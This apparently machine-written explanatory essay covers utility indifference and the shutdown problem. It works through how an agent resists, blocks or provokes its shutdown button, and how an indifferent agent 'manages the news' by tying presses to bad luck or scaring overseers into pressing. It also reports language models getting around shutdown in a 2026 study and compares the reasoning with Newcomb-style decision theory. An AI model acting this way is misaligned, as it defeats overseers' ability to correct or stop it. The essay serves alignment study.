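# Managing the news: how a utility-indifferent agent gains by tying its shutdown button to bad luck

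## The shutdown button and the utility function meant to make an agent indifferent to it

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent to be indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in *Utility indifference* (2010). The designer leaves the agent's ordinary goal unchanged and adds a compensation, so that if someone presses the shutdown button, the agent gets the score it would have expected without the press. Such an agent should neither resist the press nor seek it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, wrote out a full version in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found a flaw in it. The agent gains by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever its luck turns out bad, which they called "managing the news". The flaw follows from a short equation that can be derived from how such an agent makes any choice.

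### Why an agent would resist

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and an agent's utility is 5 for walking dry with an umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the agent stays dry whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

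Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied the same rule to a chess robot whose utility counts only games won against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low. The robot therefore picks plans that keep people away from the plug, even if it has no fear of death. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

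Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code does not help much if its goal stays the same. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that can rewrite its own code, and whose goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, will work out that the routine leads to fewer paperclips and will delete the routine. The shutdown therefore has to be part of the utility function itself.

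Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the argument shows that nearly any capable agent will resist shutdown. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, since the others may include respect for what people want. The conclusion therefore needs premises about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each one. This objection is fair, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who installs a shutdown button because the agent's goals may be wrong and so needs the button to work even if the agent doesn't care what people want.

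### Three steps and five requirements

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. First, the agent takes an act, a1. Then the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent makes one observation, o, from which it learns whether they pressed it and perhaps other things. Finally, the agent takes a second act, a2. The agent assigns each possible observation a probability that depends on a1, so its first act can change how likely a press is. The model therefore allows for an agent that disables the button or talks the programmers out of pressing it.

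The designers start with two scores. The normal utility, UN, is their first attempt at writing down what the agent should achieve, and they do not trust it. The shutdown utility, US, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues admit that a ready-made US is an unrealistic assumption: an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by letting go of its heavy machinery at once, and might need days to take the building apart. They set that difficulty aside and asked how to combine UN and US into a single utility function, U, such that an agent maximising U meets five requirements:

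1. It shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press, whether by its own hand or by getting someone else to do it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the shutdown command too.
5. In all other respects it maximises UN.

They chose the shutdown button as a small, exact case of a wider property called corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine.

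### The obvious combination, and how it fails

The first thing to try is to score the agent by UN when there is no press and by US when there is one. Take an agent for which carrying on with its work is worth 10. Shutting down after a press is worth 0, and ignoring the press is worth less than that, say −10, so the agent does shut down when the time comes. A press has a probability of 0.5. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can block it for certain at a cost of 1:

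- leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- blocking it yields 10 − 1 = 9

So the agent blocks the button. It would have obeyed a press, and it makes sure that none comes.

Raising the score for shutdown fixes this problem but can give the agent a reason to cause a shutdown. Suppose a proper shutdown is worth 20. Leaving the button alone now yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Suppose the agent can also raise the probability of a press to 0.9, perhaps by alarming the programmers, but doing so reduces the value of its normal work from 10 to 9. That reduction matters only if the button isn't pressed, so this option yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, and the agent takes it. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press it.

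With these numbers, the agent gains by blocking the button whenever shutdown is worth less than 8, and by provoking a press whenever shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Between those values it does neither, but only because tampering loses it utility. If each kind of tampering loses it 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10, the value of carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved that for any act that loses the agent utility but makes a press less likely, some shutdown score is low enough to make the act worthwhile, and that if the act instead makes a press more likely, some score is high enough.

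Thornley proved a similar result for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers, under six conditions on their preferences. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers no press, and to cause a press when it prefers one. The theorem does not cover cases where the agent has no preference either way.

A designer could instead penalise tampering, but the penalty would have to cover every way of blocking the shutdown signal. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a small example on a grid. An agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Left to itself, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, it first detours to disable the requests. If the designer rewards shutdown instead,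 it loops back to trigger requests that would not otherwise have come. The designer could penalise the detour too, but only because in so small a world the designer can list every way of blocking the signal. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never looks for ways to tamper, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and the agent then searches for a method the penalty does not cover.

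### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong had begun in 2010 with a starker scene, in which people are running an AI whose motives they do not fully understand, and someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. The obvious first move for an AI that means to defect is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI values its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator only adds a step that could go wrong. If the AI does defect, it will then most likely leave the explosives in human hands.

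A designer could try to bring this about by setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection. But the designer would need to know how much the AI values defection, and a designer who knew that would just set the value to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong's method doesn't require this knowledge. He wanted a random event, such as a quantum measurement, to trigger the explosives. The method takes each world in which the event occurs, subtracts the average utility of those worlds, and adds the average utility of the worlds that have the same history up to that point but in which the event doesn't occur. The two groups then have the same average utility, whatever the utility function rewards.

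The manoeuvre relies on the fact that adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't change which act is best. Adding a constant to US alone therefore doesn't change what the agent does after a press, only how a press compares with no press.

### The compensation term

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents that change their utility functions, and Soares and colleagues fitted a variation of it to the three-step model. They could not simply fix the shutdown score at 10. Designers cannot know in advance what carrying on will be worth to the agent, and the figure depends on what the agent does. So they let the compensation depend on the first act:

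- without a press, U = UN
- after a press, U = US + f(a1)

where

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1].

The expressions on the right are conditional expectations. Each is an average over only the cases where the condition after the bar holds, given that the agent has done a1. For example, E[UN | no press; a1] is the agent's average normal utility in the cases where a1 leads to no press.

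The first part of f is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, the score it would have expected without one. This removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expects to collect from US, which removes its reason to cause a press to collect it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a correction of the same form for an agent that switches from one reward to another. The agent receives the old rewards it will now miss and loses whatever it could have gained by preparing early for the new ones.

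The term f is well defined, although its definition looks circular because f depends on what the agent expects from US, which depends on its second act, which depends on U, which contains f. The value of f depends only on a1, which the agent has already taken when it chooses a2, so f adds the same constant to the utility of every available second act. After a press, the agent therefore picks the act that is best by US, and f can be calculated from that choice. This also meets the first requirement, since an agent that observes a press behaves exactly as a maximiser of US would, and shuts down.

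In the same example, suppose shutdown is worth 0 again. If the agent leaves the button alone, carrying on is worth 10, so f is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent scores 10 without a press and 0 + 10 = 10 after one, so its expected utility is 10. Blocking the button scores 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, f becomes 10 − 20 = −10, and leaving the button alone still scores 10. Provoking a press lowers the value of normal work to 9, so f falls to 9 − 20 = −11, and the agent scores 9 whether or not the button is pressed. The designer no longer has to find the right shutdown score, because f offsets any mistake in it.

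If blocking cannot fail, the penalty in f is an average over no cases, but this is harmless because the agent never receives f. A first act that makes a press certain does cause a problem, because the agent will then receive f, and the bonus in f is an average over worlds that cannot occur. Armstrong warned in 2010 that this calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and that what the agent does next depends on how it is programmed to handle the error.

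### What the agent ends up maximising

The result in the example holds for any numbers, so long as both a press and its absence are possible. The expected utility of a first act is the value of each case weighted by its probability:

E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[UN | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × (E[US | press; a1] + f(a1)).

Put the definition of f into the last bracket. It becomes

E[US | press; a1] + E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1],

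and the two US terms cancel, which leaves E[UN | no press; a1]. Both cases therefore have the same expected utility. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

E[U; a1] = E[UN | no press; a1].

The probability of a press no longer appears in the equation. If an act changes that probability but not the average on the right-hand side, the agent gains nothing, and if the act lowers that average, the agent loses. The agent will therefore not accept even a small loss merely to make a press more or less likely. If tampering involves no loss, the utility function ranks it equal to leaving the button alone.

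The right-hand side is also what a plain maximiser of UN would calculate if it were sure that nobody would press the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a walk-through of the 2015 results, illustrates this with a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler gets. Before the toss, the attendant promises to make the amount in the blue box match the amount in the red one. The gambler should therefore put everything in the red box, as if the coin could never pick blue.

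Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behavior "effective disbelief". An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet can't affect its reward if the coin lands heads. The indifferent agent treats its shutdown button the same way. It may accurately estimate how likely a press is, but it chooses its first action as though the probability were zero. For the same reason, it will devote no resources to making the machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

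## How to tell whether an indifferent agent will manage the news

An agent that chooses as though nobody will press its shutdown button can gain by influencing when someone presses it. Soares and colleagues showed this with a coin and a small mechanical arm.

### The coin and the arm

The agent's normal utility, UN, is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent takes its first action before the toss, then observes the coin and the shutdown button together. Its first action can be either to watch or to build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

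If the agent watches, button presses are independent of the coin. Half of the cases without a press are heads, so its expected utility given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, every tails leads to a press, so every case without a press is heads and E[UN | no press; a1] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't change the coin's odds.

The extra 5 comes from the compensation term, f. On heads the agent collects 10 from the coin, and on tails it expects 10 from US and f together. Its designers get a machine that shuts down whenever the coin lands tails.

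Now suppose that an arm is already in place and presses the button on heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent expects 0. Without the arm it would expect 5, so it removes the arm. (The paper later calls heads the unlucky result, but it means tails.) Building the first arm violates the requirement that the agent have no incentive to cause a press, and removing the second violates the requirement that it have no incentive to prevent one.

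This is consistent with the earlier result that the agent will not accept even a small loss to make a press more or less likely. A loss there meant a fall in E[UN | no press; a1], and the arm raises that average. The gain doesn't come from the number of presses. A device that presses the button at random half the time, whatever the coin does, causes as many presses as the arm. But with that device, half of the cases without a press are still heads, so the agent expects 5 and has no reason to build it.

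### A test for the incentive

A designer who wants to check for this incentive has to separate what an act really achieves from what it gains by tying the button to luck. An elementary identity does this. Count "no press" as 1 if the button stays unpressed and 0 otherwise. For any act a that leaves some chance of no press,

E[UN | no press; a] = E[UN; a] + Cov(UN, no press) / p(no press; a).

The first term on the right is the average of UN over all cases. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high scores tend to come without a press, negative if they tend to come with one, and zero if the two are unrelated. The identity holds because cases with a press add nothing to the average of the product, so that average is p(no press; a) × E[UN | no press; a]. Subtracting p(no press; a) × E[UN; a] and dividing by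 p(no press; a) gives E[UN | no press; a] − E[UN; a].

That difference is the spurious gain. For the arm that presses on tails, the average of the product is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the product of the averages is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the covariance is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives a spurious gain of 5, and the agent expects 5 + 5 = 10.

| First act | Probability of no press | Average UN | Spurious gain | What the agent expects |
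|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | any above 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Build a device that presses at random | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave an arm that presses on heads | 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Build an arm that presses on 90% of tails | 0.55 | 5 | 4.09 | 9.09 |

The last row shows that the arm doesn't have to be perfect. If it fails on a tenth of tails, the button isn't pressed on any of the heads (0.5) or on a few of the tails (0.05). Heads make up 0.5/0.55 of these cases, so the agent's expectation is 9.09. An arm that works on only one tails in ten still raises the expectation to 5.26.

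The spurious gain is also the most UN that the agent would give up for the arm. That is 5 units for the perfect arm and about 4.09 for the one that works 90% of the time. Suppose building the perfect arm lowers UN by 4 units. The designers' average score falls from 5 to 1, but the agent expects 10 − 4 = 6, so it builds the arm.

In most tasks, shutting down itself lowers UN because the work stops. The test's covariance would then be positive even for a harmless act. To avoid this, the designer should score each case where the button is pressed by what UN would have been if the agent had carried on. The coin example doesn't need this correction because nothing the agent does after the toss changes its score.

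The covariance is also positive when the agent bets on the button without touching it. For example, a bet might win 1 if the button isn't pressed and lose 100 if it is. If the probability of a press is one half, the bet loses 49.5 on average, but the agent values it at 1. The bet is bad, but it gives the agent no reason to touch the button. A designer can distinguish such a bet from managing the news by checking whether the agent's act changes the probability of a press after good luck or after bad luck, as the arm does but the bet doesn't.

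Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their equivalence between a fixed reward and "effective disbelief" only for events they call unriggable, whose probability the agent's policy cannot change. Pressing a button within the agent's reach is not such an event. But holding the probability of a press constant would not remove the incentive. An agent that replaces the random device with the arm leaves that probability at 0.5 and raises its expectation from 5 to 10.

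### Long odds

An indifferent agent can manage the news even when good luck is very unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1/1000. On average it is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so an agent that can't tie the button to the draw refuses it. Now suppose the agent can also build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Every case without a press is then a win, worth 100 − 1 = 99, so the agent buys the ticket and builds the device, which will shut it down 999 times in 1,000.

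The covariance here is only about 0.1, but dividing it by the probability of no press, 0.001, gives a spurious gain of 99.9. If the chance of winning is one in a million, the covariance and the probability of no press shrink together, and the agent still values the ticket at 99. Soares and colleagues point out that the preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely, so the agent may take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. Yudkowsky calls a button used this way an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent chooses as if it could make any unlikely event happen, so long as the button is pressed whenever the event doesn't happen.

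Long odds require a reliable device. If the device misses 1% of the losing tickets, losers outnumber winners by about ten to one among the cases where the button isn't pressed, and the value of the ticket falls from 99 to about 8. If it misses 10%, the agent no longer gains by buying. When the chance of winning is one in a million, the agent gains only if the device misses no more than about one losing ticket in 10,000. Ordinary setbacks are a more realistic worry than such gambles, because even a clumsy arm helps the agent with them.

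### Fixed weights on the two utilities

The compensation term is not the only way to get this incentive. The Arbital entry on utility indifference considers a design that has no such term and gives the two utilities fixed weights. Until someone presses the button, the agent scores an act by

0.75 × E[UN | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[US | press; a],

however likely a press really is. The weights never change, so the agent should have no interest in changing the probability of a press. But the first part contains the same conditional expectation as before, so the test applies, with the spurious gain multiplied by 0.75.

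In the entry's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid hits. Suppose UN is 100 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If the press is independent of the asteroid, UN contributes 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to the score. With the commitment, every case without a press is a miss, so UN contributes 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent therefore chooses as if the commitment had cut the risk of a hit from 99% to 25%, although the actual risk is unchanged. Similarly, it would treat a lottery ticket as 75% likely to win if it committed to pressing the button whenever the ticket lost. An agent with the compensation term would treat the hit as impossible.

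Managing the news differs from wanting the shutdown button pressed. Under the obvious combination, with neither compensation nor fixed weights, an agent facing the asteroid might seek a press because US rewards a safe shutdown and may hardly count the damage. Under fixed weights, making a press more likely does not in itself benefit the agent. The agent gains by having the button pressed when the asteroid hits, so that US scores the hit instead of UN.

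With fixed weights, US no longer cancels out, so a designer has to apply the test to it as well. If US counts the asteroid just as UN does, the agent scores 1 without the commitment and 75 with it, so it still commits. The agent also gains by arranging for the button to be pressed when shutdown happens to score well. The compensation term would have removed that incentive.

### When people hold the button

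An agent that can't reach its button can still influence the people who can. Soares and colleagues warn that it may commit to destructive acts whenever something goes badly, so that people press the button. The commitment has to be part of the first act, because the first act determines f.

Suppose a project succeeds half the time, for a score of 10, and otherwise scores 0. People press the button 10% of the time in either case, so the agent's expected score given no press is 5. The agent can commit to doing something alarming after a failure, which raises the chance of a press after a failure to 80%. The probability of a success without a press is then 0.45, and that of a failure without a press is 0.1, so the expected score given no press rises to 4.5/0.55, or about 8.2.

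The alarming act may do damage, but the agent counts that damage only when people see it and still don't press. This has probability 0.1, out of a total probability of 0.55 for no press, so the agent counts less than a fifth of the damage. It would accept harm of up to 17.5 units of UN, although the project is worth only 10 if it succeeds. If the act is frightening enough to bring a press every time, the agent doesn't count the damage at all. This is the most worrying feature of the incentive, because the acts most certain to make people press the button are likely to be the most harmful.

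The problem can also arise when people control the button instead of an arm that presses on heads. Designers don't trust UN, so they may want to press the button just when the agent has received very good news by the standard of UN, such as control of a great deal of money. Those presses remove the best cases from the agent's average, which gives it an incentive to alter the people so that they no longer press after such news.

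Carey and Everitt (2023) proved in *Human Control* that utility indifference makes an agent obey and benefit its user under certain conditions. One condition is that the acts that maximise this average leave the user vigilant, meaning they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than stopping it. An agent breaks this condition if it alters its programmers so that they don't press the shutdown button when shutdown is justified.

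Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the problem in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a computer scientist who suggests scaling the two utilities so that the AI expects the same from each. They answer that this works only for a moment, because after a setback the AI expects less from its normal work and so prefers the shutdown utility. The computer scientist's next idea is equivalent to an AI that believes the button can't be pressed. Such an AI gains by terrifying its user into pressing the button after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to presses, it reasons as if setbacks can't happen.

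They describe this as an injury to the AI's beliefs, but the agent in the 2015 design can know that the coin is fair and still build the arm.

### From the model to real systems

The result is hard to dispute within the model because it follows from algebra, and Carey and Everitt derive the same result in their own framework. They also describe indifferent agents as having no incentive to control the shutdown instruction. The arm is a counterexample if control includes deciding when the instruction comes.

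The proof doesn't cover a setback that the agent learns about well before the button press. In the three-step model, the agent learns about the coin and the button in a single observation, and f depends only on the first act. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many acts and observations would need compensation terms for every partial history, but they leave this complication out. If the designer recalculates the compensation after the bad news, the agent may have nothing left to gain from a press.

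*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that plans as if its button will not be pressed. The agent runs a car factory and receives a related kind of compensation. It knows that people will press the button at the end of the sixth time step to stop the production of petrol cars. In that step it still halts production to build an improvement that would double its output of petrol cars, and it never uses the improvement. This run shows effective disbelief, but it doesn't test whether an agent would tie the button to luck, because the agent knows in advance when the press will come.

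It is harder to draw conclusions about trained AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that real AIs don't have utility functions that programmers can set as they like. They compare the model to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, and argue that real-world complications won't make the problem easier. Their argument is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that a system built without this utility function will have this incentive.

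Experiments on shutdown mostly concern the simpler incentive to avoid it. Hudson found that standard training methods produced agents that resisted correction even in very basic grid worlds. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. None of these models received compensation for being shut down, and the task gave them no reason to care whether a shutdown followed good or bad luck.

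## What the phrase meant in decision theory, and how far it fits

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute among philosophers over how to rank acts. Evidential decision theory recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends the act that the agent expects to bring about the best results. The two usually agree, and the phrase began as a complaint about what evidential decision theory recommends when they don't. Soares and colleagues remark that their agent's behaviour "seems reminiscent" of evidential decision theory, but they don't develop the comparison. The comparison matters to a designer because an agent that reasons causally should avoid the fault if evidential reasoning is its source.

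### Acts as news items

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In a later chapter, *Decision*, he gives its scoring rule as

des A = E(u | A).

Here A is a proposition, such as "I take the umbrella", and u is utility. The desirability of A, des A, is the average utility over the cases in which A is true. Choosing an act makes its proposition true, but the rule also scores propositions that nobody can make true. A person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without affecting the weather, and the rule puts that preference on the same scale as a preference between acts. An act's score is therefore how glad the agent would be to learn that it had performed the act. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow quotes Jeffrey's reason, "you make the news", for seeing no difference between preferring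 something as news and preferring it as an act.

Jeffrey's rule has no term for causes, and often it doesn't need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Jeffrey's rule avoids this mistake because the student is more likely to pass in cases where he studies.

### Newcomb's problem

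The trouble comes when an act is a sign of something good that it doesn't cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Jeffrey's rule then gives

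- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the rule recommends taking only the closed box. But the $1,000,000 is already either in that box or not. If m is the probability that it is there, taking only the closed box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is. Someone who takes only the closed box gives up $1,000 to get good news about what it contains.

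The predictor can be much less reliable than that. Lewis (1979) calculated in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two ways of ranking the acts give different results once the predictor's average reliability exceeds 0.5005.

Jeffrey discusses a more down-to-earth case, based on a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a bad version of one gene promotes both. A smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the bad version. Carriers have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For smokers with the good version, the figures are 50% and 1%. The chance of cancer is then 9.3% among those who continue and 2.5% among those who quit, so quitting is good news. On Jeffrey's figures for what the smoker cares about, quitting scores 1.8 points more than continuing. But if the smoker knew which version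 they carried, continuing would score higher in either case, by 4.2 points with the bad version and 4.96 with the good. Quitting would deprive the smoker of a pleasure and give them better evidence about their genes, but it wouldn't help prevent cancer.

### The causal theory and Lewis's charge

Stalnaker made the objection before the phrase was coined. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972 and published in 1980, he remarked that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. Such a person acts to change the evidence while knowing that the facts will stay the same. Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that it *would* happen if the agent performed the act, instead of by its probability given the act. Since the choice can't affect a prediction already made, the million has the same probability on both choices, and taking both boxes has the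 higher expected utility.

Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed this idea in a discussion paper that they published in 1978. They distinguished two quantities. One, V, uses ordinary conditional probabilities and measures an act's value as news. The other, U, uses Stalnaker's probabilities and measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They argued that only the second is genuine expected utility. (Their U is a way of scoring acts, unlike the U of the shutdown problem, which is the utility function that the designers give the agent.)

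In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis accuses the noncausal theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant seeking good news about matters the agent can't control. His complaint doesn't apply to a student who studies and so gets the good news of having passed. The phrase seems to be Lewis's own. It doesn't appear in his 1979 paper or in Stalnaker's letter, though Jeffrey's "you make the news" may have inspired it.

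The two theories differ in one place. Let K stand for everything the act can't influence, such as what is in the closed box. Then

- evidential score of A = sum over K of P(K | A) × E(u | K, A)
- causal score of A = sum over K of P(K) × E(u | K, A)

The causal theorist still averages utility over cases in which the agent performs the act, but doesn't let the act change the weights on facts that were already settled. Conditional averages are therefore not a mistake in themselves. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) argues that a proper formulation of causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's theory as its underlying account of rational desire.

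### Jeffrey's two defences

Jeffrey accepted for a time that taking both boxes was right, and he tried to get that answer within his framework. In the 1983 second edition of his book, he required a choice to be ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines a ratifiable act as one that still looks best once the agent supposes it has chosen that act. An agent that has settled on one box is 99% sure the million is there, so it expects $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. An agent that has settled on both boxes expects $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from taking one, so taking both is ratifiable.

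The requirement fails in other cases. Skyrms imagines a mean demon that predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and punishes it if the prediction is right. Whichever act the agent settles on, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. A nice demon that rewards correct predictions makes both acts ratifiable, which leaves the choice open. The definition also needs a list of the facts the agent can't influence, and drawing up that list takes the kind of causal judgement that Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Jeffrey reports in the notes to *Decision* that ratifiability failed in certain cases.

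By then Jeffrey had come to think that Newcomb problems aren't real decisions. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each result given each act stays fixed while the agent makes up its mind, and only the probabilities of the acts change. In the smoking case, a gene drives both the act and the result. As the smoker becomes surer whether he has the gene, the probability of cancer given smoking changes too. Jeffrey argues that such a smoker is finding out what the gene has already made likely, and has no free choice between continuing and quitting.

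Jeffrey also objects that the usual descriptions of these problems contain too much information. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable for each choice, and 99% of its predictions of each kind come true. Together, these figures imply that, before the agent begins to deliberate, its probability of taking both boxes is exactly one half. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, in which every step looks sound but the whole can't exist.

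The philosopher James Joyce replied that Jeffrey underrates what agents know about their own choices. A person's beliefs about what they are about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of the act. Deciding creates evidence about the act that can outweigh any earlier correlation. The person can therefore regard themselves as free to choose either option, and Newcomb's problem remains a counterexample. This reply seems right at least for Newcomb's boxes, since nothing prevents a person from reaching for the second one.

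### Riches, and news worth managing

A simpler defence of taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that he never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had set it aside for people who choose irrationally and his closed box was already empty when he chose. He doubts that this answer will persuade his opponents. He tries to construct a reverse case, in which a predictor announces that it will reward whatever choice is irrational by the evidential standard, but the case is contradictory, because a convincing promise of a million for a choice makes that choice rational by that standard. He concludes that the argument about riches ends in a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* defends the same view. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a defender of two boxes conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates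 over the long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

Gallow also thinks that causal theorists go too far when they ignore all the news an act carries. In one example, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death waits in the city he predicted the traveller would choose. If the traveller goes to Damascus, the probability that Death is there is 90%. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 60%. Suppose survival is worth 10. The standard causal theory recommends Aleppo while the traveller's probability of going there is below 0.8, and Damascus once it is above 0.8, so the advice changes as the traveller begins to follow it. Gallow instead compares how much good each choice would do, given that the traveller makes it. A traveller who goes to Aleppo expects 4 there and would expect 6 in Damascus, so that choice is worse than the alternative by 2. A traveller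 who goes to Damascus expects 1 and would expect 9 in Aleppo, so that choice is worse by 8. Aleppo therefore carries the better news about the act itself. Gallow still ignores news about what the world has already provided, and so takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The arm and the boxes

Neither Soares and colleagues nor the decision theorists tested the comparison with the indifferent agent, so the argument below is new. It rests only on the definitions.

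The agent's reasoning does resemble that of a person who takes one box. That person judges the choice by the cases in which they make it, and in 99% of those cases the box contains the million. The agent that builds an arm to press its button on tails judges the arm by the cases without a press, and in all of those the coin lands heads. Each choice determines which cases count and gets credit for the good luck in them, even though the person has no control over the contents of the box and the agent has none over the coin.

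But the evidential agent conditions on its own act, while the indifferent agent conditions on a later event, the absence of a press, which its own act helps to bring about or prevent. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor creates the correlation between the choice and the money before the agent chooses, whereas the agent with the arm creates the correlation between tails and presses by building a machine.

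To see whether this difference matters, give the same utility function, U, to an agent that reasons causally. This agent treats the coin as the fact its act can't influence. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 by US, and people press the button half the time if the agent only watches. The compensation f is then 5. On heads the agent scores 10 without a press and 5 with one, an average of 7.5. On tails it scores 0 without a press and 5 with one, an average of 2.5. If the agent uses the arm, which presses the button only on tails, f rises to 10. The agent then scores 10 on heads and 0 + 10 = 10 on tails.

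| Choice | Good luck (million in the box, or heads) | Bad luck (empty box, or tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Watch the coin | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10 |

A causal theorist takes both boxes because that is better whatever the closed box contains. By the same reasoning, a causal theorist with this utility function builds the arm, because that is better whichever way the coin lands. The arm actually raises U, through the term f. So replacing an evidential reasoner with a causal one, without changing U, would not remove the incentive to build the arm.

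Jeffrey's repairs to evidential decision theory would not stop the agent from building the arm either. Building it is ratifiable, because an agent that has settled on building the arm still expects 10 from it and 5 from watching. It is also a real decision by Jeffrey's later standard, because the arm links tails to presses however likely the agent thinks it is to build one. Some evidential theorists argue that an agent that notices its own inclinations will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because once it knows which way it is leaning, its final choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Such self-knowledge would not remove the link between tails and presses, because that link comes from the arm rather than from the agent's inclinations.

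The argument about riches also applies differently here. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up with more money. Agents that build the arm end up with more U than agents that watch, but they don't get more UN, and UN is what the designers wanted.

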